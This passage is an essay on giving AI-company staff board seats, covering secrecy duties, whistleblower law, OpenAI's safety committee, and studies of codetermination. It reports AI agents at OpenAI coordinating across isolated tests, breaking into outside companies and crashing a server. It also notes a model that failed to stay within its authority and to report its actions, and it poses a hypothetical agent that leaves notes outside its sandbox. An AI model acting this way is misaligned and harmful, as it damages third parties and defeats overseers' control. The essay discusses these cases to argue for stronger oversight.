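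Even if that claim succeeded, it should not extend to the employees who vote. A fund is a small organisation with its own reasons to keep secrets. If each person who hears a secret independently has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 0.05% among five trustees and 41% among Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. The charter should say whether the trustees may see board papers and forbid them to pass the papers on.

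### Germany's secrecy duty

German worker directors have been under strict secrecy rules for decades. The Stock Corporation Act requires every supervisory board member to keep the company's secrets, especially confidential reports and discussions. A member who reveals a secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year, or two years at a listed company. The maximum rises by a year if the member did it for money or to cause harm. Prosecutors can act only if the company asks them to.

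Worker directors must keep the board's secrets even from the works council, although council members may share company secrets with worker directors. A person who sits on both bodies has to remember where they learned each fact.

A German company can't make everything secret. In a 1975 case about Bayer, the Federal Court of Justice held that a company's own rules can neither tighten nor loosen the statutory duty of confidentiality. A worker director may therefore tell the staff what is not confidential, and makes the initial judgment about what that is. German experience suggests that staff can accept a director who leaves a great deal out, although they usually also have a works council to keep them informed.

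### Secrets at an AI developer

Some information could do harm if the wrong people got it. Details of how a company protects its model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, would help someone steal them. A test report on an unreleased model may explain how to get it to assist with a cyberattack. Most employees have no access to such material, and their right to vote for a director does not justify giving it to them.

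Incident reports, by contrast, may need to stay secret only temporarily. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into several companies, including the software company Hugging Face. A full account on the first day could have helped other attackers exploit the same weaknesses. Once the victims have fixed those weaknesses, embarrassment is often the main remaining reason for secrecy, and the worker director should press for a summary that all staff can read.

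The director can tell staff the least about classified contracts. Disclosing classified information can be a crime whatever the motive, and a board seat does not come with a security clearance. US rules let a contractor's board formally bar directors who lack a clearance from seeing classified material. Only US citizens can normally get a clearance, which rules out many AI researchers. An excluded director can still ask what the unclassified terms allow and vote on whether the company should do such work.

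People can lose their jobs in a dispute over information. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company had allowed two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, but he denied it.

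OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust that the researchers' open letter did not mention. In the statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three what the breach of trust was. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence.

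Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also quotes the researchers as writing that they had dealt with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If that is true, they were fired anyway. A single director normally has no power to authorise the release of company information. Colleagues who ask a worker director whether they may talk to an outside evaluator need written permission from someone who can give it, and so does the director.

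### Inside information

Once a company's shares are listed, a director who reports carelessly to staff can also commit a securities offence. Inside information is non-public information that would matter to an investor, such as a postponed launch or a planned takeover. If a worker director at Anthropic told colleagues that a major model was two months late and one of them sold shares, that colleague could be guilty of insider trading. The director could be liable too, even without trading. American law generally requires that the director gained something from passing on the information, but giving it to a friend as a gift can be enough.

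European law is stricter, because passing on inside information can be an offence even if nobody trades. The leading case, *Grøngaard and Bang* (2005), concerned Knud Grøngaard, a staff-elected director of the Danish financial group RealDanmark. In August 2000 he told Allan Bang, the head of a finance workers' union, about a planned merger, and Bang told three colleagues. The EU's Court of Justice held that such disclosures are lawful only if they are closely linked to the person's duties and strictly necessary for carrying them out. Denmark's Supreme Court acquitted both men in 2009, after years of criminal proceedings. Consulting one union leader about a merger that threatened jobs was defensible, but emailing the whole staff would not have been.

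### Going outside the board

A director who believes the company is hiding a danger should normally raise it with the board first and have the objection recorded. If that fails, the director may go to the authorities. Several laws protect people who do this, but most of these laws were written for employees, so a worker director who still has a regular job at the company is usually better protected than an outside director or a union official.

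| Law | What it protects | Does it cover a worker director? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Reports of catastrophic risk from frontier models, or of breaches of the act | Only as an employee whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| California's general whistleblower law | Reports of suspected lawbreaking | As an employee |
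| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, United States | Reports of fraud at listed companies | As an employee |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports of breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes, it expressly includes board members |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act, Britain | Reports of crimes, dangers and other wrongdoing | As a worker, usually because of the regular job |

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not a leak to a journalist or a message to the whole staff. A safety tester elected to the board would probably qualify for this protection. A salesperson probably would not, even if both had read the same alarming report, and would have to rely on the general law. SB 53 protects against retaliation at work, so it may not help a director who loses only the board seat.

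California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors at least once a quarter, except with a director accused in the report. A worker director should read these reports closely and must not try to find out who wrote them.

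Two federal rules cover directors as well as employees. Nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible breach of securities law. And a person is not liable under trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. Neither rule allows anyone to disclose classified information to someone without clearance.

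The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of serious AI dangers even when those dangers break no law. As introduced, it covers current and former employees and contractors but does not mention directors. Congress is not known to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The simplest way to protect directors who make such reports is for the company to promise in their contracts not to punish good-faith reports to a regulator.

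### A reporting protocol

The board should adopt written rules before the first staff election, so candidates know what they can promise. The table gives a version for a listed developer. An item in the last column can move to another column once the company makes it public.

| Subject | Publish within two working days | Share after written clearance | Never share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The meeting | Date, attendance, general agenda headings, staff questions that the director raised | Reasons for a decision, the director's own vote | Other directors' remarks and votes |
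| Safety tests | Results already public | A summary for a model not yet released | Details that would help someone misuse a model |
| Incidents | Facts already public | A summary, once the victims know and have fixed the weakness | Unfixed weaknesses, the identity of a whistleblower |
| Security and government work | Contracts already announced | Changes that affect employees' daily work | Protection of model weights, classified material |
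| Jobs and pay | Decisions already announced | Planned job cuts, when formal consultation starts | The company's bargaining limits, individuals' personal data |
| Finance and law | Published results | The effect of an announced deal on staff | Unpublished results, takeover talks, legal advice |

The company secretary should check even the routine report for inside information, which is quick if the format is always the same. The director should submit the exact wording of anything in the clearance column. The secretary would have five working days to approve it, propose changes or refuse with a reason. The director could appeal to the full board, so that managers do not have the last word on reports about themselves. Once a year, the director could tell staff how many requests the company had refused, without naming the subjects.

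Staff can speak much more freely to the director than the director can to them. Before each board meeting, the director should invite questions from staff and talk privately with anyone who wants to. Company policy should state that telling the worker director about a safety concern does not break any confidentiality rule, unless the information is classified. The director can then raise the concern with the board without naming the employee, and tell the employee afterwards that the board has heard it.

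## Using the seat to oversee safety

A worker director can rarely stop an unsafe release alone, but they can make sure the board hears about a problem before it decides, and that the other directors cannot later claim they didn't know.

### From a staff warning to a board decision

Boards learn about safety mostly from managers, who summarise what more junior managers told them. After a few rounds of summary, a tester's "we don't know why it did this" can become "no blocking issues" without anybody lying. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Courthouse News reported her saying that the board did not have a high degree of confidence that it was informed.

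OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a team noticed as early as May that agents from supposedly isolated tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the board's safety committee heard about any of this before the attack.

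A colleague might have told a worker director about the messages in May, but the director would then have had to see their importance when the team that found them did not. Three days passed between the crash and the new tests, much less than the usual gap between board meetings. A board seat is better suited to problems that build up over weeks, such as a habit of skipping tests, than to emergencies.

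The director will also hear little if staff are afraid to talk. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak, Engadget reported. They had already lost their jobs when they addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and its safety committee, among others, according to Financial Express. They could have approached a worker director earlier, if there had been one, though that might not have protected them.

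After hearing a warning, the director should ask for the documents behind the managers' summary. Narrow requests work best, such as a request for the testers' own report and a list of planned tests that nobody ran. If the director asks for "everything on safety", managers may send thousands of pages the night before the meeting, too late for the director to read them.

The next obstacle is the agenda, which the chair usually sets with the chief executive. A director can raise a subject without notice, but the others will have read nothing about it and will probably postpone it. Bylaws often let a set number of directors call a special meeting, so a lone worker director may need an ally. The terms of a staff seat should give the director the right to put a safety item on any agenda and attach their own paper.

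Board committees do much of the detailed work, and the full board often accepts their advice. A worker director on the safety committee can question the testers in person, while one who is not on it may learn about a dispute only after the committee has settled it.

If the board still decides to go ahead, the director can vote against and ask for the reasons to appear in the minutes. One vote seldom changes the result, but the written reasons can matter later because the board has a legal duty to monitor serious risks.

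### The duty to monitor critical risks

Directors of a Delaware corporation must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's compliance with the law and its most serious risks. The duty is named after *Caremark* (1996), a Court of Chancery ruling about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a system that reports risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it, for example by ignoring clear signs of danger or wrongdoing. Either breach requires bad faith and counts as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot protect its directors from paying damages for it.

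Stockholders hardly ever won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in its products killed three people in 2015. Managers had received worrying inspection results for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule about what managers had to report. The Delaware Supreme Court let the stockholders' suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

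The Court of Chancery followed the same reasoning in a 2021 ruling on Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and employees' safety complaints did not reach the directors. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns. A worker director could do part of both jobs by bringing safety experience to the board and passing on concerns from employees.

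These cases give a worker director strong arguments for a safety committee, a regular agenda item on safety and written rules on which incidents managers must report. A developer that earns its money from AI models would struggle to deny that model safety is mission critical. A written warning from the director may itself be a red flag. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited stockholders who investigate a board to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so they are much more likely to find a dissent recorded in the minutes than one sent by email.

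The duty is easy to meet, however. A board that seriously discusses a warning for an hour and then approves the release has probably complied, even if the decision turns out badly. Courts are also more willing to punish directors for ignoring lawbreaking than for taking a business risk, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal. California's SB 53 has reduced this latter problem by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties if it breaches the framework it wrote for that law.

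A worker director who hears about a serious danger from colleagues and says nothing could be in a worse legal position than one who never heard about it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Fan and Nguyen propose changing company law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. OpenAI already has one. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body and could delay a release until its concerns were met. Company leaders would brief it on tests of major models, and it would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Its members were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

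The committee stayed with the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can order precautions or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. As its chair, Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives the board's regular papers.

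He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had also delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but OpenAI has not published which models were delayed or why. The contract and the company's definition of "safety and security" are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

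The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that it has its own staff, so it may depend on the company it oversees for information. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a new system in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the board's committee may oversee them, so the committee might not see every one.

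Staff can sometimes delay a model's release without a board seat. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model as a Critical cybersecurity risk for the first time, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Four weeks later, the company held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the head of safety systems as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. The public doesn't know how many other staff warnings have failed.

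Paul Christiano's appointment that month gave the committee a member who can judge such warnings himself. The OpenAI Foundation made him a director of the nonprofit and a member of the committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so Axios was wrong to report that he was joining both boards. He is the second director, after Kolter, to sit only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the addition of a second such director within one year among the state's conditions.

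### Where a staff member could sit at OpenAI

An OpenAI staff member could join the company's board, the Foundation's board or both. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board, and employees do not count as independent. Altman is the only employee on that board now, so there is room for another. But only independent directors may sit on the board's committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations, so a worker director could not join the committee most concerned with risk.

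A special share that let staff elect a company director would need the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation would also have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. It would be much simpler for the Foundation to hold a staff ballot and appoint the winner.

A place on the Foundation's board and its safety committee would be more useful for safety. The memorandum does not bar employees from either, and the committee can halt a release without winning a vote on the company's board. If the committee's four original members still serve alongside Christiano, a staff member would have one vote in six. But an employee of the company would oversee their own managers on a committee that OpenAI calls independent. A contract protecting the person's job would help, as would a rule that they leave the room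 when the committee reviews their own team's work.

OpenAI could also improve the committee without giving staff a vote. The memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation, free of charge, any employees it reasonably needs. The committee could ask for two or three safety researchers to read test results for it and report only to Kolter during that work. The board would not have to change, but staff would have no say in who was chosen unless the Foundation let them nominate people.

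### Alternatives to a board seat

Some AI safety researchers have suggested that one of Anthropic's alignment researchers should report directly to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ideally, the trust would employ this person, so that Anthropic could not dismiss them, and they would own no shares. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, the trustees were to receive reports on a model's dangerous abilities before its release. The researcher could tell them what those reports left out.

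Such a person would have neither a boss nor a stake in the share price, the worker director's two main weaknesses. But they would have no vote, and the trustees' main power is to replace directors, which is a slow way to stop an imminent release. Colleagues might also confide less in someone they had not chosen.

Having no vote would matter less than it may seem for a staff observer who can see the board's papers and speak at meetings. The more serious problem is that the board could send them out when it discusses a failed test. Kolter's right to attend is part of OpenAI's agreement with California, so it does not depend on the company board's goodwill. A staff observer should have equally firm rights.

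The union members at Google DeepMind asked for an independent ethics body instead. It could include philosophers and human rights lawyers as well as engineers, and none of them would owe a duty to shareholders. But a company can easily ignore a body that only advises. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted eight to four to recommend against even a limited trial of Taser-armed drones. A few weeks later, after a school shooting, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Their resignations had more effect than the board's vote, but they could not use that form of pressure again.

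In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

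A worker director hears what colleagues say at lunch and, unlike the assessors, can listen to anyone without asking permission, but is less independent and can publish very little. The two would work well together because the assessors could test suspicions the director picked up from staff, and the director could press the board to widen the assessors' access.

### EDF and Hinkley Point C

In July 2016, the board of the French energy company EDF voted on whether to build two nuclear reactors at Hinkley Point in England, a project then priced at £18 billion. Employees elected six of the board's 18 members, according to France's financial markets regulator (AMF, 2020). EDF's finance director had resigned in March over the project's risk to the company's finances. Another director, Gérard Magnin, resigned on the day of the vote for similar reasons.

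The board approved the project by ten votes to seven. The Independent reported that the six worker directors voted against it, along with Laurence Parisot, a former head of the French employers' federation. If two supporters had switched sides, the board would have rejected the project. The six worker directors therefore made the vote close, even though the state controlled the company.

Immediately after the vote, the British government announced it would review the project again. Five of the six worker directors sued at the end of August to annul the board's decision. AFP's *EDF board members sue to overturn Hinkley Point plan* (2016) reported their claim that the chief executive, Jean-Bernard Lévy, had not passed on crucial information he knew before the meeting. According to NS Energy, their unions said the government's representatives had known too, and that there had been "no justification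 to rush".

Lévy denied knowing about the British review in advance. EDF (2016) announced in a press release that he would take legal action against a union that had accused him of lying, and against anybody else who repeated the claim. A worker director at an AI developer who accuses the chief executive of hiding a test result should expect an equally strong reaction.

The Paris Commercial Court ruled on the worker directors' case in February 2017, and the investment decision stood. *Administrateurs salariés de société anonyme* (2017), a law journal's report of the judgment, confirms the vote of ten to seven. Britain had already approved the project in September 2016 on the terms EDF's board had accepted in July, as EDF announced after a further board meeting.

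EDF's works council brought a separate case over the information it had received. In August 2016 a court refused to suspend the board's decision, but in September 2018 the Paris court of appeal found that the council had been given too little information. Energy Review MENA's *Paris court gives reason to the CEC* (2018) reported that EDF had a month to hand over the complete report on the project and had to consult the council again. The dispute then went to France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2020). The 2018 ruling came more than two years after the board's decision. Court action would be even less use to a director who wants a test report before a model's release in three weeks.

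The worker directors were right to worry about the cost, which EDF estimated in January 2024 at £31 billion to £35 billion in 2015 prices. But they opposed the project mainly because of the financial risk to their employer, not because they thought the reactors were unsafe. Their votes show that worker directors will resist a chief executive when the company's future is in danger. The votes are weaker evidence that they would do so when the risk falls mainly on outsiders.

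### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Worker directors held half of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board in September 2015, when American regulators accused the company of cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen had fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised a test and reduced emissions only during it.

Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen argued in *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015) that codetermination helped cause the company's emissions scandal. In their view, the worker directors cared most about jobs and pay, and so did the state of Lower Saxony, which held a fifth of the votes and two board seats. The Porsche and Piëch families controlled most of the other votes. As long as the company kept growing and its German factories stayed busy, they thought, the board had almost no independent directors with a strong reason to question managers.

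An earlier scandal at Volkswagen supports their argument. The company secretly paid Klaus Volkert, its works council leader and a member of its supervisory board, nearly €2 million in special bonuses, and paid for his private pleasures on business trips. A court sent him to prison in 2008. A company that can buy the goodwill of the workers' leader gets less scrutiny from the board than it would with no worker directors, because employees think somebody is watching on their behalf.

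Defenders of codetermination reply that the shareholders' ten representatives did not discover the fraud either. Carmakers with and without worker directors also faced emissions cases. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary, which had no worker directors, pleaded guilty in 2022 to a conspiracy over diesel emissions. Daimler, where workers held half the seats, paid about $1.5 billion in 2020 to settle American claims of emissions cheating. Volkswagen was also unusual in having a dominant family and a state government as major owners, so it is hard to blame any single feature of its board.

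Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that some of its engineers had objected to the emissions-cheating software in 2006, and that a senior manager had told them to carry on and not to get caught. This was nine years before the scandal broke. The company had ten worker directors, but there is no sign that the warning reached any of them, and adding another probably would not have helped. The engineers needed a director they knew and trusted, and a clear rule that they could speak to that person without their manager's consent.

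### Equinor's safety committee

Employees elect three directors of Equinor, a Norwegian oil company about two-thirds owned by the state. Its annual reports have listed one of these employee-elected directors, Stig Lægreid, as a member of the board's safety, sustainability and ethics committee. Having an employee-elected director on the board's safety committee is the arrangement that would suit an AI developer best.

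Nobody seems to have measured what difference the employee's place on the committee makes. Equinor has reported a falling rate of serious incidents in recent years, but a major fire at its Hammerfest gas plant in September 2020 closed the plant for more than a year and a half. Norway's oil industry also has a strict regulator and strong unions, so a good safety record would not prove that the committee caused it.

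Norwegian law also gives workplaces elected safety representatives, who can stop work that they believe puts workers' lives or health in immediate danger. The employer or the regulator then decides whether it can resume. These representatives can act much faster than a board. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by letting an elected researcher pause a training run or test for 48 hours while the safety committee reviews it. The pause would cost money, and a nervous researcher might use the power too often, but it would have been far more useful than a board seat during the events of early July at OpenAI.

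### Studies of accidents and misconduct

There are few good studies of worker directors and safety. The best evidence on health comes from Finland, which in 1991 gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representatives in decision-making bodies. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared how companies above and below the threshold changed after the law took effect. They found at most small improvements in job quality, including workers' health. Their interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives helped information flow but did not give workers much more power.

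Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols (2019) compared large listed German companies using an index of the strength of codetermination. Companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to have concrete environmental policies, such as targets for cutting pollution, but no more likely to make symbolic commitments, such as joining the United Nations Global Compact. Companies with strong worker representation may also differ from others in ways that explain this result. The study measures policies rather than pollution, and a company's reputation for sustainability can be misleading. A leading sustainability index ranked Volkswagen first among carmakers days before the emissions scandal broke.

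Studies of unions have found larger effects. Alison Morantz (2013) compared American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010 and found that unionised mines had about a seventh to a third fewer traumatic injuries, after allowing for differences such as mine size. They also had fewer deaths, though the estimates varied widely. But the union's members work underground, where they can see a bad roof and refuse to stand beneath it, and the union does not usually have a seat on the board.

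No known study isolates the effect of worker directors on major accidents or corporate fraud. Such events are rare, so a study would need hundreds of companies over many years to detect even a large effect. The argument for using a staff seat to oversee AI safety therefore depends mostly on how well information would reach the director and what the director could do with it.

### One release, from first warning to vote

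Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent in three weeks. The developer's board has nine members, including one worker director, and a safety committee of three outside directors. During testing, the agent sometimes leaves notes for other agents outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

| Day | What happens | Where the seat helps | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
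| 1 | A tester reports the notes, and her manager records a minor bug | She can go straight to the worker director | She may be afraid, or may not see why the notes matter |
| 4 | The director asks for the test logs | Managers have to supply them even if they think the bug is trivial | A five-day deadline uses up more than a quarter of the time left before release |
| 9 | The logs show the behaviour in 14 of 200 runs, but the board's summary mentions no serious problem | The director can show the other directors both documents | A director from the sales team may not understand the logs |
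| 10 | The chair wants to wait for the regular meeting on day 40 | The head of the safety committee agrees to meet sooner | Without an ally, the director has to wait until after the release |
| 13 | Managers tell the committee that they have fixed the bug, because 20 new runs were clean | The director asks how much 20 clean runs prove | The committee may not let the director attend |
| 17 | Three of 60 further runs show the behaviour | The committee learns that the fix has probably failed | Managers can argue that monitoring will catch the problem |
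| 20 | The full board votes | The director can argue, vote and record a dissent | Eight other directors can outvote them |

The question on day 13 is the director's most valuable contribution. Before the fix, the agent left notes in 7% of runs. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row would still be 0.93²⁰, or 23%, so the managers had weak evidence that it worked. It takes 42 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and 60 to bring it close to 1%. A director who runs such tests for a living would probably notice this weakness, which a retired banker might miss.

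At the final meeting, the safety team asks for six more weeks. Managers propose to release the agent on time, but only to 1,000 customers and with extra monitoring. The board accepts their plan by six votes to three. The worker director votes against it, and the minutes record the three failures in 60 runs. Without the worker director, the agent would probably have gone to every customer on day 21, with the bug still on the list of minor faults.

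If the agent later causes serious harm, stockholders will find the dissent in the minutes. They would probably still lose a *Caremark* case, because the directors considered the warning and took precautions. At OpenAI, the safety committee could have halted the release on day 17 without asking the company's board, so a place on that committee would be more useful than a seat on the board.

The timetable also assumes that the agent does no harm before its release. If it had escaped from its sandbox on day 5, the worker director would still have been waiting for the logs.

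## What codetermination and union board seats have changed elsewhere

Norwegians who work for companies with worker directors earn more than other Norwegians, and their pay falls less when business is bad, but this is because those companies tend to be larger and to employ more union members, not because of the worker directors. Large, unionised companies pay better with or without a worker director. The same differences in size and union membership affect any comparison between companies with and without worker directors.

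### Separating the director from the company

Researchers can't observe the same company both with and without worker directors, so they estimate what the directors change by comparing companies that a rule requires to have them with similar companies that it exempts. The rule must separate the companies for a reason unrelated to how well they were doing. A headcount threshold or a cut-off date can work.

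*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of method matters. The study uses linked Norwegian records on about 1.5 million workers and 128,000 companies from 2004 to 2014, and first follows people who changed jobs. Workers who moved to a company with worker directors gained about 4% in pay compared with colleagues who moved to a company without them. Workers who moved in the opposite direction lost about 3%. When a company's value added (its revenue minus the cost of its inputs) fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% if it had worker directors and by 0.9% if it didn't.

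These advantages disappeared once the researchers allowed for company size and the share of staff in unions. Norwegian employees can claim board seats once their company is large enough, starting at 30 employees, so the researchers also compared companies just above and just below the cut-off. Many more of the companies above it have worker directors, but their wages are no higher. Pay also did not change significantly in the years after a company got its first worker director, compared with companies that got theirs later. Few if any measures of company performance changed either. Blandhol and her colleagues conclude that workers would not benefit from a law requiring board seats.

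### Germany's cut-off date

Germany accidentally created an even cleaner test. Until August 1994, every German stock corporation, whatever its size, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board unless a single family owned it. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. As a compromise, companies of that size registered before 10 August 1994 kept their worker directors, while newer ones didn't need any.

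*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares 229 stock corporations registered within two years of that date. It also examines 12,639 private limited companies from the same period, whose rules had not changed, to check whether companies founded in 1993 differed from those founded in 1995 for some other reason. Parliament passed the law within weeks of the compromise, so founders had little time to exploit the cut-off, and the data show no rush to register after it. The rule clearly affected boards, as workers held 30% of the seats at the older small listed companies and 3% at the newer ones.

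The researchers estimated each company's pay premium, which is how much more it pays than other employers would pay the same people. Worker directors raised it by about 1%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, was -2% to 4%, which rules out a large pay rise but not a small one. Pay was no more equal within companies with worker directors, and workers did not get a larger share of what the company produced.

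Jäger and his colleagues found that companies with worker directors had about 64% more fixed assets per employee, such as buildings, machines and patents. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted the opposite in 1979. They expected workers with control rights to start "eating it up", meaning that they would turn the company's assets into pay, and they thought investors would foresee this and put in less money.

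That number is imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 167%. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, put the increase in long-term capital at 40 to 50%, a range that makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. The safest reading is that worker directors did not deter investment. If they increased it, the reason may be that they take a longer view than shareholders do, or that they help managers expand the company for its own sake with money that would otherwise have gone to dividends.

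The study found no effect on profits, but it had no data on dividends or share prices, so shareholders could still have been worse off. The companies were also small, typically with about 50 full-time employees, or about a hundredth of Anthropic's workforce.

### Finland's right to be heard

*Voice at Work*, the most recent of the strong studies, covers productivity, layoffs, pay and workers' health after Finland's 1991 law for companies with at least 150 employees. Harju and colleagues published it in a journal in 2025, but the estimates here come from their 2024 version. They compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with those that had 50 to 149, and followed both groups until 1997.

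The law left employers and staff to negotiate how workers would be represented. If they couldn't agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on either the board or the management group, and the employer chose which. In a 1992 survey, 70% of the companies with worker representatives had put them on the management team, where they almost never had a vote. VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance* reports that staff used the default right at only about 15% of the companies covered, while 40% negotiated something else, such as an advisory panel or regular meetings with top managers. The study therefore measures the effects of requiring managers to listen to staff much more than the effects of giving staff a vote.

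Output per worker rose by about 7%. The share of employees who left each year for unemployment or other non-work fell by about 2.2 percentage points; it had been about 16% before the law. Most of these exits were probably layoffs. Harju and colleagues tested many outcomes, which makes it more likely that some results arose by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall in exits was still clearly statistically significant, but they do not list the productivity gain among the results that remained significant.

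Finland was also in a deep recession at the time, and unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%. Representatives may have persuaded managers to find alternatives to layoffs, or helped staff believe that the company really was in trouble and accept sacrifices. Either effect would be less useful at a company that is hiring as fast as it can.

The table gives the main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

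| | Norway | Germany | Finland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What workers gained | A right to board seats | A third of the supervisory board | A right to representation, often without a vote |
| Pay | About -1%, not clearly different from zero | +1% (-2% to 4%) | +2% (0% to 4%) |
| Fixed assets per worker | No clear change in company outcomes | +64% (0% to 167%) | +4% (-6% to 14%) |
| Output per worker | No clear change in company outcomes | +6% (-15% to 32%) | +7% (1% to 14%) |

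None of the three studies found the damage that critics of worker directors predicted, but the German estimate for output is too imprecise to rule out a serious loss or a large gain.

### Older studies that found costs to shareholders

Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004) that large listed German companies where workers held half the board seats had stock market valuations 31% lower than those where workers held a third. In *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck found that listed American companies where employees held at least 5% of the votes as shareholders invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks, grew more slowly and were less productive than others.

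These results are compatible with the newer ones because the researchers were asking different questions. Gorton and Schmid compared boards where workers held half the seats with boards where they held a third, while Jäger and his colleagues compared a third with none. A few worker directors may well cost shareholders nothing, while many cost them a lot. Gorton and Schmid also measured share prices, which the later German study could not do because most of its companies were unlisted. Faleye and his colleagues studied employees who owned stock, most of whom had not elected a director.

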